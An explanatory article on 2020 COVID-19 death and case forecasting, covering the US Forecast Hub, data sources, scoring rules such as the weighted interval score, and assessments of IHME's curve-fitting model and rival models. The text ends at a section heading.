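# COVID-19 forecasting hubs and the 2020 comparisons of machine-learning county forecasts with the IHME model

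## What was being forecast in 2020, and how a forecast is scored

During 2020, dozens of research groups, companies and individuals published forecasts of how many COVID-19 cases and deaths US health departments would report in the following weeks or months. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington, produced one widely cited set of forecasts. In April 2020 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a shared repository to which many teams submitted forecasts in one format so that the organisers could pool them and score them together. Some machine-learning teams built models for single counties and compared them with IHME's forecasts.

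How good these forecasts looked depended on which counts they predicted and which score the comparison used, and either choice can change how forecasts rank.

### The targets

The hub's main targets were weekly. "Incident" deaths or cases are those newly reported in a given period, as opposed to the cumulative total. Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, set out what teams could submit:

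| Outcome | Places | Horizon | Quantiles per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident cases, weekly | nation, states, counties | up to 8 weeks | 7 |
| Incident deaths, weekly | nation, states | up to 20 weeks | 23 |
| Cumulative deaths, weekly | nation, states | up to 20 weeks | 23 |
| Incident hospitalisations, daily | nation, states | up to 130 days | 23 |

The horizon is how far ahead a forecast predicts. A quantile is a value with a stated probability that the outcome will fall at or below it, so 23 quantiles describe in some detail what a team thought might happen. Case forecasts included only seven because the country has over 3,000 counties, and using all 23 would have made the files unwieldy.

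Weeks ran from Sunday to Saturday. If a team submitted between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020, its "1 week ahead" forecast covered deaths reported from Sunday 11 October to Saturday 17 October. The hub did not accept county forecasts of deaths, so teams that wanted to predict deaths by county had to arrange their own comparisons.

All of these targets are counts of reports. A forecaster had to predict the epidemic and also the paperwork that followed it.

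### Why deaths are easier to forecast than cases

A newly infected person takes about six days on average to develop symptoms, according to CDC's *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* (2020). *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19* (Levin, Hanage and colleagues, 2020) puts the mean time from first symptoms to death at 15 days for people aged 18 to 64 and 12 days for older people. The death appears in official figures about a week later. These averages add up to roughly 25 to 28 days from infection to reported death, but the spread is wide. The same paper gives about six weeks as the upper limit of the 95% range for the time from symptoms to report alone. The reporting delay can distort the curve by itself. In England, deaths peaked on 9 April 2020, but reports of deaths peaked on 22 April, according to *Nowcasting COVID-19 deaths in England by age and region*.

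A case report needs only symptoms, a test and a laboratory result, so it usually arrives sooner, but it is a less complete record. *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*, a study of New York City, distinguishes three problems: people with mild or no symptoms who never get tested, the delay before others get tested, and the further delay before their results are announced.

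Deaths lag infections, which gives death forecasts an advantage over case forecasts. Most of the people whose deaths will enter the statistics in the next two weeks have already caught the virus, and many are already in the case counts. Someone forecasting cases two or three weeks ahead has to predict infections that have not happened yet, which depend on what people and governments do in the meantime. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) states that reported cases are a leading signal for deaths, but that ordinary surveillance data contain no clear leading signal for cases. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022), the hub's main assessment of its death forecasts, also suggests that deaths may be more predictable because they lag.

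The advantage should shrink at about four weeks, when the deaths to be forecast come increasingly from infections that have not happened yet. Case counts may give even less warning, because infections take time to appear in them. *Graphical Trajectory Comparison to Identify Errors in Data of COVID-19* found only 11 days between the early US peaks in cases and in deaths. It also found that Brazil's deaths peaked 23 days before its cases, so the lag between peaks is only a rough guide. The ratio of reported cases to later deaths also shifts whenever testing expands or the age of the infected changes, so a model cannot simply multiply last month's cases by a constant.

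### Johns Hopkins and the New York Times

The United States had no single, timely official count at county level when forecasters first needed one, so two outside organisations collected figures from state and local health departments.

The Center for Systems Science and Engineering at Johns Hopkins University published its dashboard on 22 January 2020 (*Geographical tracking and mapping of coronavirus disease COVID-19*). By July the team was gathering reports from more than 3,500 locations and updating hourly, though people still checked sources by hand (*Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*). The hub used the Johns Hopkins counts of cases and deaths as its ground truth for scoring forecasts.

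Dozens of New York Times journalists compiled a rival series by following news conferences and data releases and calling officials to ask how they categorised cases. The Times counted each case or death on the day an authority first announced it, and assigned it to the place of treatment when that was known. When a Florida resident died in Los Angeles, the Times recorded the death in California, though Florida officials kept it in their own records. The Times stopped updating the series in March 2023.

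Both sources published running totals, and analysts subtracted one total from the next to get the new deaths for a day or week. Backlogs and corrections can therefore distort the count of new deaths. If a health department finds 60 old deaths in a backlog and announces them together, a county that normally reports 10 a week shows 70. If it removes "probable" deaths (those without a confirming laboratory test) from the total, the week's new deaths can be negative. Negative counts occurred 11 times in the data that Cramer and colleagues used to assess death forecasts, and they left those weeks unscored.

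Johns Hopkins tried to spread backlogs over the correct dates when it knew them. For Middlesex County in Massachusetts, it spread a batch of probable cases reported on 12 June 2020 back over the period from 15 April, according to *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data*. When it did not know the dates, the backlog often remained in the data as a spike. Daily figures also follow the working week. *Development of the United States Environmental Protection Agency's Facilities Status Dashboard* describes counties that reported little or nothing at weekends and then a surge on Monday or Tuesday. Weekly totals remove most of that pattern, but a model's score on daily county deaths depends partly on how well it predicts which days offices are open.

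Data sources also differed in the geographic units they used. The Times treated New York City's five counties as one place, reported Kansas City separately from the four counties it overlaps, and had a separate entry for cases whose county was not yet known. OpenNews (2020) compared four sources that spring and found similar overall trends, but USAFacts, another compiler, split New York City into its boroughs. The scores of two county models may therefore not be fully comparable if they were calculated from different sources.

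In a prospective test, forecasters submit their numbers before anyone knows the outcome, and the hub time-stamped submissions so that others could verify this. In a retrospective test, modellers apply their model to past data. Unless they recover the counts as reported at the time, the model trains on revised figures that no forecaster had then. Knowing how the wave turned out can also influence the model's design, often unintentionally.

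### Three ways of making a forecast

Curve fitting is the simplest approach. The modeller picks a shape that epidemics tend to follow and finds the version of it that best matches the counts so far. One common choice for cumulative deaths is the logistic curve,

D(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the final death toll, r sets how fast the curve climbs and t₀ is the day on which daily deaths peak. After the fit, the forecast is just the rest of the curve. This needs little data and no theory of transmission. But early in a wave many values of K fit the past almost equally well, and the shape itself dictates the future: daily deaths on a logistic curve must fall as fast as they rose, whatever happens to the rules on social distancing.

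Compartmental models represent transmission. The standard SEIR version divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), exposed but not yet infectious (E), infectious (I) and recovered or otherwise removed (R), and moves them along:

dS/dt = −βSI/N  
dE/dt = βSI/N − σE  
dI/dt = σE − γI  
dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which an infectious person passes on the virus when everyone is susceptible, 1/σ is the average time before an infected person becomes infectious, and 1/γ is the average time they stay infectious. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity and no precautions. The modeller estimates deaths by applying a fatality rate and a delay to the infections. Such a model can represent a lockdown as a fall in β, which a fitted curve cannot do directly. But the modeller has to assume a value of β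 for next month, and small differences in that value compound. CDC's planning scenarios used reproduction numbers from 2 to 4. One infection leads to 32 new infections in the fifth round of transmission at the lower value and 1,024 at the higher.

Machine-learning models learn from many examples instead of starting with an assumed curve or mechanism. The modeller pairs inputs (recent counts, the age of the population, movement data from mobile phones) with what happened next, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match. Several teams used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a neural network that reads a time series step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Part of the appeal of county data is that it provides thousands of series to learn from. In spring 2020, though, the series were a few weeks long and covered almost nothing but the first rise, so a network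 had hardly any examples of a decline or a second wave.

Many systems mix these approaches. *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models* lists deep learning, compartmental, statistical and ensemble models among the hub's entries. An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models into one.

### Forecasts and projections

A forecast is an unconditional statement about what will be observed, while a projection describes what would follow under stated assumptions, such as schools staying closed until June. CDC drew this distinction when it said that its planning scenarios were not predictions of the epidemic's effects.

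If a projection assumes closed schools and the schools open, a large error may show only that the assumption failed. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the schools had stayed closed. The hub therefore asked for unconditional forecasts, which should allow for all the ways that policy and behaviour might change. Cramer and colleagues concede in the mortality paper that most individual models still rested on explicit or implicit assumptions about those changes. Scoring them as forecasts is still fair if readers used them as forecasts, but the score reflects both the assumptions and the model.

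### Scoring a single number

Suppose a team gives one number ŷ for each of N outcomes y. The mean absolute error is

MAE = (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

and the root mean square error is

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²]

Root mean squared error (RMSE) weighs large misses more heavily than mean absolute error (MAE) does. A model that misses four counties by 10 deaths each has an MAE and an RMSE of 10. If it instead gets three exactly right and misses the fourth by 40, its MAE is still 10, but its RMSE is 20. A forecaster minimises expected absolute error by reporting the median of the possible outcomes, and expected squared error by reporting the mean. The possible outcomes of an epidemic have a long upper tail, so the mean is often noticeably higher than the median.

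Populous places dominate both averages. One could instead divide each error by the outcome and average the percentages, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues advise caution about this in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021). A forecast of 2 deaths when 4 occur would then score as badly as a forecast of 200 when 400 occur, though the second error matters far more to a hospital system.

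### Scoring a range

A single number also leaves out how sure the team was. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Its coverage is the share of outcomes that did fall inside:

coverage = (number of outcomes with l ≤ y ≤ u) / N

where l and u are the lower and upper ends. Over many forecasts, 95% intervals should cover about 95% of outcomes. If they cover 60%, the team was overconfident. Coverage is easy to understand and easy to cheat, since a team could give an absurdly wide interval 19 times out of 20 and an absurd one the twentieth time, and score a perfect 95%.

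So a useful score has to charge for width as well as for misses. For an interval at level 1 − α (a 50% interval has α = 0.5), the interval score does this:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l  
IS = (u − l) if y is inside  
IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u

A lower interval score is better. If a forecast's 50% interval is (40, 60) and the outcome is 30, the width is 20. The outcome is 10 below the lower end and 2/α is 4, so the penalty is 40 and the score is 20 + 40 = 60. For a 95% interval the multiplier would be 40, because a team that claims near certainty should get a larger penalty for being wrong.

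This example comes from the mortality paper by Cramer and colleagues, who call the 40 a penalty for underprediction. It is actually a penalty for *over*prediction, because the outcome fell below the forecast interval. The error doesn't affect the total, but it matters to anyone using the breakdown to see whether a model tends to forecast too high or too low.

The pinball loss scores one quantile at a time. For a quantile q at probability level τ,

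loss = τ(y − q) if y is at or above q  
loss = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

The asymmetry is deliberate because a 97.5% quantile should rarely lie below the outcome. When it does, the penalty per unit of error is 39 times as large as when it lies above.

The ends of the 50% interval above are the 25% and 75% quantiles. With an outcome of 30, the loss is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 for the lower end and 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 for the upper end. They sum to 15, which is the interval score of 60 multiplied by α/2 = 0.25. The two losses always sum to α/2 times the interval score. If the outcome is inside the interval, they are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which sum to α/2 times the width. If the outcome is below the interval, they are (1 − α/2)(l − y) and (α/2)(u − y), which sum to (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y), again α/2 times the interval score. The same result follows by symmetry if the outcome is above the interval.

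The weighted interval score, or WIS, combines K intervals and the median m:

WIS = [w₀|y − m| + Σ wₖ ISₖ] / (K + ½)

With the usual weights, w₀ = ½ and wₖ = αₖ/2, each term wₖ ISₖ is the sum of two pinball losses, as just shown, and ½|y − m| is the pinball loss of the median. The bracket is therefore the sum of the pinball losses over all 2K + 1 quantiles. Dividing by K + ½, which is half of 2K + 1, gives twice their average. If the team in the example also gave a median of 50, its WIS is (10 + 15)/1.5, or about 16.7. The three pinball losses are 7.5, 10 and 7.5, and their average is about 8.3, half the WIS. If a machine-learning paper reports average pinball loss and a hub reports WIS on the same quantiles, the hub's scores are twice as large but the rankings are the same.

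For deaths, the hub calculated the WIS from the median and 11 prediction intervals, ranging from 10% to 98%. The WIS has the same units as the data, so it can be read as a number of deaths. If a team gives the same number for every quantile, the WIS equals the absolute error, which allows a rough comparison between teams that stated their uncertainty and teams that did not.

### Honest uncertainty

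Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The interval score is proper, as the (40, 60) interval illustrates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance of an outcome below 40. Raising the lower end by one death would narrow the interval and take one point off the score, but it would also add four points to the penalty whenever the outcome fell below the interval. A 25% chance of four points averages one point, so the two effects cancel and the forecaster has no reason to move the lower end from 40. If the chance of an outcome below the lower end were 30%, raising it would add 1.2 points on average and remove only one, so the forecaster would do better to lower it. The WIS is also proper because it is a weighted sum of proper scores.

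Proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently, so propriety alone does not determine which one to use. The logarithmic score, used in earlier influenza forecasting contests, is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The hub could not compute it from quantiles alone, and it can disagree with the WIS. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, one centred on 60 and one on 80 with a slightly narrower spread, when the outcome is 190. The first gets the better logarithmic score because its wider tail gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The second gets the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles lie closer to 190. The second forecast seems more useful for planning hospital beds, though both would have left the hospital short. Bracher and colleagues say the logarithmic score, which is harsher, may be more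 suitable where a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

### Why every comparison needs a baseline

Whether a WIS of 50 is good depends on how many deaths are being forecast. It would be excellent for weekly national deaths in the winter of 2020 but terrible for a county that reports three deaths a week. Scores also rise and fall with the epidemic, so a team that submitted forecasts only in quiet weeks looks better than one that also submitted them during the winter surge.

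A model's score is compared with that of a baseline, a deliberately simple forecast for the same places and weeks that usually assumes the latest count will persist. This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds because most weeks resemble the week before. The hub's baseline used last week's count as its median and based its uncertainty on past weekly changes. The hub's relative WIS expressed each model's score relative to that baseline, adjusting for which forecasts the model had submitted.

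A comparison with IHME alone cannot show whether a new county model is more accurate than a persistence forecast, which repeats last week's figure. If IHME did worse than persistence in some period, the county model could be clearly more accurate than IHME and still less accurate than persistence.

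## The IHME projections: how they were made, criticised and tested

IHME published its first COVID-19 projections on 26 March 2020. Nautilus (2020) reported that the University of Washington's medical school, other hospital systems and state governments had asked for them. The institute's director, Christopher Murray, and its forecasting team described the first version in a preprint, *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020). They predicted 81,114 deaths in the United States over four months, with a 95% interval from 38,242 to 162,106. They expected demand to peak in the second week of April, when hospitals would be short of 64,175 beds in total and 17,309 intensive-care beds.

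IHME had little competition at first. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) tested four models of daily deaths in New York State. IHME's forecasts began eight days before the next team's, which started on 2 April, and the other two teams started in the middle of the month. By then, speakers at White House press conferences had cited IHME's figures. According to *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, an April 2020 article from the health news site STAT reprinted by KQED, the Trump administration used the projections in writing its national guidelines, and they were reportedly influencing its thinking on when to reopen the country.

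States used the projections for more concrete decisions. Officials in Hawaii had to decide whether to convert hotel rooms or a convention centre into extra wards. They had few or no epidemiologists to advise them and turned to IHME because its forecasts were on the web, according to *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling*. Hawaii had recorded fewer than five deaths at the time. For states with so few deaths, IHME used the ratio of hospital admissions to deaths from the seven US locations with the most cases, so a forecast for Honolulu's hospitals rested largely on data from elsewhere.

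### A bell curve for daily deaths

Most early forecasters used compartmental models. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, IHME's team objected that these models generally projected that most of the population would catch the virus and millions would die, and that most could not account for people changing their behaviour. The team fitted a curve to reported deaths instead. Aravkin (2020), writing for IHME, wrote that the team chose a curve with only a few parameters because people can interpret it, it picks out a signal from noisy data, and its rigid shape keeps long-range forecasts stable.

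The formula is in *Appendix B* (2020), IHME's technical account of its method. The team first tried the logistic curve and then found that another S-shaped curve, built from the Gaussian error function, matched the data better. Cumulative deaths per head by day t are

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + (2/√π) ∫ exp(−τ²) dτ], with the integral running from 0 to α(t − β)

Here p is the final level, α sets the speed of the epidemic and β is the day of the peak. On day β the integral runs from 0 to 0, so D(β) = p/2. In the model, exactly half of all deaths have therefore happened by the peak, whatever the data.

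Daily deaths are the slope of this curve. Differentiating the integral gives exp(−α²(t − β)²) multiplied by α, because the upper limit moves by α each day. The constants p/2 and 2/√π multiply to p/√π, so

D′(t) = (pα/√π) × exp(−α²(t − β)²)

This is the bell curve, which peaks at pα/√π on day β. It depends on time only through (t − β)², so, like the logistic curve, it must fall as fast as it rose.

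For a rate parameter of 0.1 per day, daily deaths 14 days after the peak are exp(−0.01 × 196) = exp(−1.96) of the peak value, or about 14%. If a state peaks at 1,000 deaths a day, the curve gives:

| Days after the peak | Share of the peak | Deaths that day | Change over the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61% | 613 | −39% |
| 14 | 14% | 141 | −77% |
| 21 | 1.2% | 12 | −91% |
| 28 | 0.04% | 0.4 | −97% |

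The last column shows a problem with the bell curve. In a compartmental model with a steady reproduction number below one, infections fall by roughly the same percentage every week, and deaths later do the same. On the bell curve, the percentage decline grows every week until the epidemic is practically over. Real epidemics can do this if people keep tightening their precautions, but a state that holds its precautions constant, or relaxes them a little, will have a longer tail.

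IHME's national prediction that the first wave would be practically over by early June also follows almost entirely from the choice of curve, once the height and date of the peak are given. Nautilus reported a predicted peak of 2,271 deaths on 15 April. Setting pα/√π equal to 2,271 and p to 81,114 gives an α of about 0.05. This is lower than in the example because states peaked on different dates, which makes the national curve wider than any single state's. A single bell curve with that α falls below ten deaths a day 47 days after the peak, on 1 June. The preprint predicted that this would happen between 31 May and 6 June.

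### How social distancing set the date

Early deaths alone were not enough to determine the date of the peak, so IHME estimated it mainly from the timing of government orders. The team counted the days between a place's death rate passing 0.31 per million and the introduction of four measures: school closures, closures of non-essential businesses, stay-at-home recommendations and severe travel restrictions. They adjusted the count when only some measures were in force. In one of three weighting schemes, a day with one measure counted as 0.67 of a day of unchecked growth, a day with two as 0.334, and a day with three or four as zero. Six days with one measure followed by six with two would therefore count as about six days of unchecked growth.

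The team then added the time that Wuhan had taken to peak after its lockdown, and rescaled the result so that Wuhan's value was 1. The peak day β was this number multiplied by a coefficient, which the team estimated from places that had already peaked. On 10 April an algorithm picked 31 of 107 locations as candidates, and IHME's experts kept 19. Each location's coefficient could differ from the average, but it stayed close to the average if the location had little data.

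The forecast also assumed that policy measures already in force would stay in force and that any missing ones would be introduced within a week (from 17 April, within three weeks). The formula did not allow for measures being lifted.

By mid-April the data showed peaks that were flatter and more lopsided than a bell curve. IHME responded by adding up 13 copies of the fitted bell curve, with peaks two days apart, and fitting a weight between 0 and 1 for each copy to the data. The sum can have a broad top and uneven sides. But the last copy peaks only 12 days after the original estimate, so the change delayed the bell curve's rapid fall but did not remove it. With α at 0.1, even the last copy would be down to 14% of its own peak 26 days after the original peak date.

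### The epidemiologists' objections

The best-known critique was *Caution Warranted*, a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) objected that IHME's was a statistical model with "no epidemiologic basis". They compared it to Farr's law, an old method that treats every epidemic as a normal curve, shifted and stretched to fit. They noted the usual problem that many curves fit early data, and added that hardly any complete curves existed to learn from. The fullest was from Hubei province, where the government had imposed harsher restrictions than anyone else and had done so after only 17 deaths.

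They argued that IHME wrongly assumed distancing policies have the same effect everywhere. This slightly overstates the problem, since the model adjusted the coefficient for each place. But states with few deaths, which most needed a forecast, had little data to base that adjustment on.

Their numerical evidence was that the forecasts were volatile. On 27 March IHME predicted 10,243 deaths for New York. Three days later it predicted 15,546, and KQED gives 16,262 for 3 April. The forecast for Massachusetts rose from 5,625 on 8 April to 8,219 on 13 April. Theo Vos, a professor at IHME, replied that such changes were well within the published uncertainty bounds. This is correct for New York, where the first interval ran from 5,167 to 26,444. A forecast based on little data should also change as more arrives. Volatility alone is therefore weak evidence against the model, and the better test is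 whether outcomes fell inside the intervals as often as IHME stated.

Ruth Etzioni, an epidemiologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, feared that officials would credit their own policies when forecasts fell, even though the earlier forecasts had been unreliable. IHME (2020) had cited new data when it lowered its estimates of hospital need on 5 April, and its headline was that the emerging peaks confirmed that social distancing works.

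Perencevich and Sewell (2020), who reviewed the model for the state of Iowa, were less critical. They considered its central forecast of 420 deaths, with a peak on 26 April, reasonable, but said IHME understated the risk of a much worse outbreak.

### Did the intervals contain the outcomes?

Sally Cripps, a statistician at the University of Sydney, led a team that checked IHME's early forecasts of daily deaths by state. She told STAT that even for forecasts one day ahead, the true number had fallen outside the 95% interval 70% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

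*The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason IHME's early intervals were too narrow. IHME fitted its curve to cumulative deaths and at first computed its intervals with a standard formula that assumes each day's error is independent of the last. Errors in cumulative totals are not independent, because each day's total includes the previous day's. Suppose a health department adds 200 old deaths to its total. Every later total is also 200 higher, so after ten days the data contain ten copies of one error. The formula treats them as ten separate errors and shrinks the uncertainty by about two-thirds, even though copies of the same error do not average out.

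Cumulative totals also make daily fluctuations look smaller. If one day's report is 100 deaths above the curve, the discrepancy is 2% of a cumulative total of 5,000 but 20% of a daily count of 500.

In early April IHME replaced the formula with a more empirical method. The team repeatedly hid the latest part of each location's data, forecast it from the rest and recorded the errors. With one day of data, the standard deviation of the next day's error was 1.00 on a logarithmic scale, so a 95% interval ran from about one-seventh of the forecast to seven times the forecast. With 33 days of data, the standard deviation was 0.31, which reduced that factor of seven to about 1.8. This was a large improvement in principle, but IHME used only the spread of past errors, not their average. If forecasts had been running too low, the new intervals were wider but still centred too low.

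Chin and colleagues, including Cripps, tested forecasts up to 14 days ahead for New York from late March to 5 June. The table shows how often daily deaths fell outside the 95% intervals.

| Forecasts | Outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| IHME, 24 to 31 March | 45.7% |
| IHME, 3 April to 3 May | 26.0% |
| IHME, from 4 May | 47.4% |
| Youyang Gu, whole period | 31.1% |
| University of Texas | 14.6% at one day, 67.5% at 14 days |
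| Los Alamos National Laboratory | 40.0% at one day, 9.1% at 14 days |

The April intervals did better partly because they were very wide, of the order of 300 to 2,000 deaths a day. IHME's model was not the only overconfident one. The Texas team had tried to fix IHME's intervals by fitting daily deaths instead of cumulative ones and allowing for correlated errors. But it kept a bell-shaped curve, though with parameters that could change over time, and the better treatment of errors did not overcome the problems with that shape. Its intervals were the best of the four one day ahead but very poor two weeks ahead, when its forecasts tended to be too low.

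Central forecasts were poor as well. Across all four models, only 10.2% of predictions came within 10% of the count that each team had used for training. This was a severe standard, because daily deaths in New York fluctuated with reporting and the sources disagreed with each other. IHME trained on the New York Times series, which began to include probable deaths on 7 May and spiked. Gu and Los Alamos trained on daily reports from Johns Hopkins. In a corrected Johns Hopkins series, New York had a negative number of deaths on 19 April. Only two combinations of model and data source had more than 30% of predictions within 10% of the count: IHME scored against the Johns Hopkins daily reports, and Los Alamos scored against the Times. Neither team had trained on the source that gave it this result, which suggests that the scores depended a good deal on luck with the data.

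Chin and colleagues also did not compare the models with a baseline, so their figures show that all four models were overconfident about New York's daily deaths, but not that a persistence forecast would have done better.

The errors they found in the intensive-care forecasts are harder to excuse, because IHME had built the model to make such forecasts. The intervals IHME published from 25 to 31 March for the number of intensive-care beds in use on 1 April were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, yet lay entirely above the true number. From the third week of April, the forecasts were too low. In late April, IHME predicted that New York would need no intensive-care beds for COVID-19 by mid-May, which is what one would expect from the tail of a bell curve.

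Chin and colleagues connect exaggerated forecasts of bed demand with New York's decision to discharge more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes. The state issued that directive on 25 March. IHME's first forecast has the same date but was not made public until the next day. Fear of overrun hospitals may well have prompted the decision, but that fear can hardly have come from IHME's model.

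### IHME's defence

IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States more than doubled* (2020), published on 20 May, argued that the institute had designed its first model to find out when each state's hospitals would be under most pressure, not to predict the end of the pandemic. It also argued that the forecast of about 81,000 deaths had assumed strict distancing in every state until at least the end of May, which did not happen. By 20 May IHME was predicting 143,357 deaths by the end of August, with an interval from 115,378 to 207,364.

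The second argument treats the number as a projection that depended on a policy, which is a reasonable defence for deaths in June and July but not for those in April. In early April IHME had lowered its forecast for the whole first wave to about 60,000 deaths. The country passed that figure before the end of the month, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*, and had recorded more than 125,000 by 1 July. Most deaths reported in late April came from infections nearly four weeks earlier, before the White House announced its blueprint for reopening in mid-April, so relaxed rules cannot have caused them. The error more likely came from the shape of the model's curve, as IHME partly acknowledged when it listed flatter and longer peaks among its reasons for the revision.

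The original interval for the national total was wide, and it did contain 125,000. Readers who ignored the range and took 81,114 or 60,000 as the forecast were badly misled, unlike those who planned for the upper end. Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, argues that the criticisms of the model are simple to state but surprisingly complicated to assess, and that part of the failure lay in how the public and policymakers interpreted it. Still, IHME's website and press releases led with the central numbers, even though Jewell and colleagues had suggested in April that the institute show only the band of uncertainty, without a central line.

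### Three models under one name

IHME changed its method twice in the spring of 2020, and "the IHME model" refers to different things depending on the date. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, date the changes as follows:

| Public releases | Method |
|---|---|
| 25 March to 29 April | Curve fitted to deaths |
| 4 May to 26 May | Curve fit, followed by an SEIR model |
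| From 29 May | Spline relating deaths to cases, followed by an SEIR model |

IHME's May hybrid model used the fitted curve to estimate deaths, and its SEIR stage then used that estimate to forecast transmission. The SEIR stage removed the original model's worst restriction by allowing forecast deaths to rise again if people moved around more. IHME's forecast of US deaths nearly doubled on the day it switched to the hybrid.

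On 29 May IHME replaced the bell curve entirely with a spline, a flexible line made of short polynomial pieces, to relate the logarithm of cumulative deaths to the logarithm of cumulative cases. The SEIR stage remained and used information on testing, government mandates, mask use and the seasonal pattern of pneumonia. *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States* (Reiner, Barber and colleagues, 2020) used this version for its state-level scenarios of the following autumn and winter.

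Machine-learning teams, including those at Caltech and Google, later compared their county models with IHME's. Any model that beat the April curve was outperforming a method that IHME abandoned within six weeks.

### Youyang Gu's model

Youyang Gu, an independent data scientist and recent MIT graduate, built one of the most closely watched rival models on his own. He began publishing forecasts on 2 April 2020. In May Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, called Gu's model the most accurate one for COVID-19 deaths.

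People often described Gu's model as machine learning, which was true in a limited sense. It was an ordinary SEIR simulation with three reproduction numbers: one for the period before any precautions, one for the period under restrictions and one for after reopening. The learning was a grid search, in which a program ran the simulation with many combinations of parameters, compared the simulated deaths with the Johns Hopkins counts and selected the settings that matched best. Gu thus kept the structure that IHME had rejected in March. Because reopening had its own reproduction number, projected deaths could level off or rise again after the first peak, which IHME's April curve did not permit.

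Gu's intervals were also too narrow, as the New York results show, but they improved. The share of daily deaths that fell outside Gu's 95% intervals at 14 days was 48.3% before 1 May and 13.6% from then on. Gu stopped producing forecasts in the autumn of 2020.

### The comparison of global models

Friedman and colleagues looked well beyond New York, a single state whose first wave was unusual. They screened 386 forecasting models and kept those that predicted deaths in at least five countries, looked at least four weeks ahead, and offered both downloadable results and an archive of dated past forecasts. Seven qualified: the models from IHME, Gu, Los Alamos, Imperial College London, MIT (called Delphi), a machine-learning group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and the University of Southern California (called SIKJalpha). Many of the other published models were excluded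 because nobody could check what they had predicted.

The main score was the median absolute percent error in cumulative deaths. For each forecast, the team calculated the absolute difference between predicted and reported deaths as a percentage of reported deaths, then took the median across places and dates. Before scoring, they shifted each forecast up or down to match the reported total on its release date, so that no forecast was penalised merely for using a different source of death counts.

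For models released in October 2020, errors at six weeks ranged from 7 to 13%, with SIKJalpha at 6.9% and IHME at 9.4%. Across all the models, the error grew from 1.0% at one week to 26.9% at 12 weeks. SIKJalpha (23.7%) and IHME (24.6%) were again the best two at 12 weeks, and Delphi had the largest error (36.4%). At six weeks the pooled error was 11.4% in high-income countries but 29.8% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, where many models missed the winter surge. Friedman and colleagues suggest that models without a seasonal effect were at a disadvantage because they tended to predict flat or falling deaths.

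They call this performance surprisingly good, but the error is low partly because it is measured on cumulative deaths. These include everyone who died before the forecast, and no model can get those wrong after the shift. If a country has had 100,000 deaths and has 10,000 more over the next six weeks, a forecast of no further deaths is off by 10,000 out of 110,000, or 9.1%, which is slightly better than IHME's 9.4%.

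In an earlier round of the same team's analysis, in July 2020, the pooled four-week error in cumulative deaths fell from 25.1% for April releases to 10.2% for June releases. The error in weekly deaths barely changed, from 65.1% to 67.0%. The cumulative error fell because the total of past deaths had grown, so mistakes of the same size made up a smaller share of it, and not because the models had become any better at predicting weekly deaths.

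Predicting the date of the peak remained difficult too. The median error was 8 days one week before a peak and 29 days eight weeks before. Six weeks before, it ranged across models from 15 days for SIKJalpha to 34 for the UCLA model. Forecasters tended to predict the peak about a week too early, and their error was only slightly smaller for second and third peaks (16 days) than for first peaks (19 days). A date that is typically off by two or three weeks would be of limited help to a hospital that needs a month to hire staff or build a ward.

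The July analysis treated IHME's three versions as separate models:

| IHME version | Error in cumulative deaths | Error in the date of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fit | not among the best three at six weeks (April releases) | 16 days (March) and 23 days (April), six weeks ahead |
| Curve fit with SEIR | 11.6% at six weeks (May releases) | not among the figures singled out |
| Spline with SEIR | 6.4% at four weeks (June releases) | not among the figures singled out |

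Among April releases, IHME's curve-fitting model had the smallest error in peak timing at six weeks, 23 days, and Gu's model had the largest, 36 days. This gives some support to IHME's claim that the first model was a tool for finding peaks. For the size of the death toll, Los Alamos (26.5%) and Gu (26.7%) had the smallest errors at six weeks, and the IHME curve did worse. IHME's hybrid model came first among May releases, ahead of Gu at 13.1%, and its spline version came first in June, with 6.4% against Gu's 6.5%.

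Sudhakar and colleagues later wrote that IHME's third version had performed best of the seven in the comparison. This claim barely fits the June releases and does not fit the October ones, in which SIKJalpha was ahead at both six and 12 weeks.

### Judges with a model in the contest

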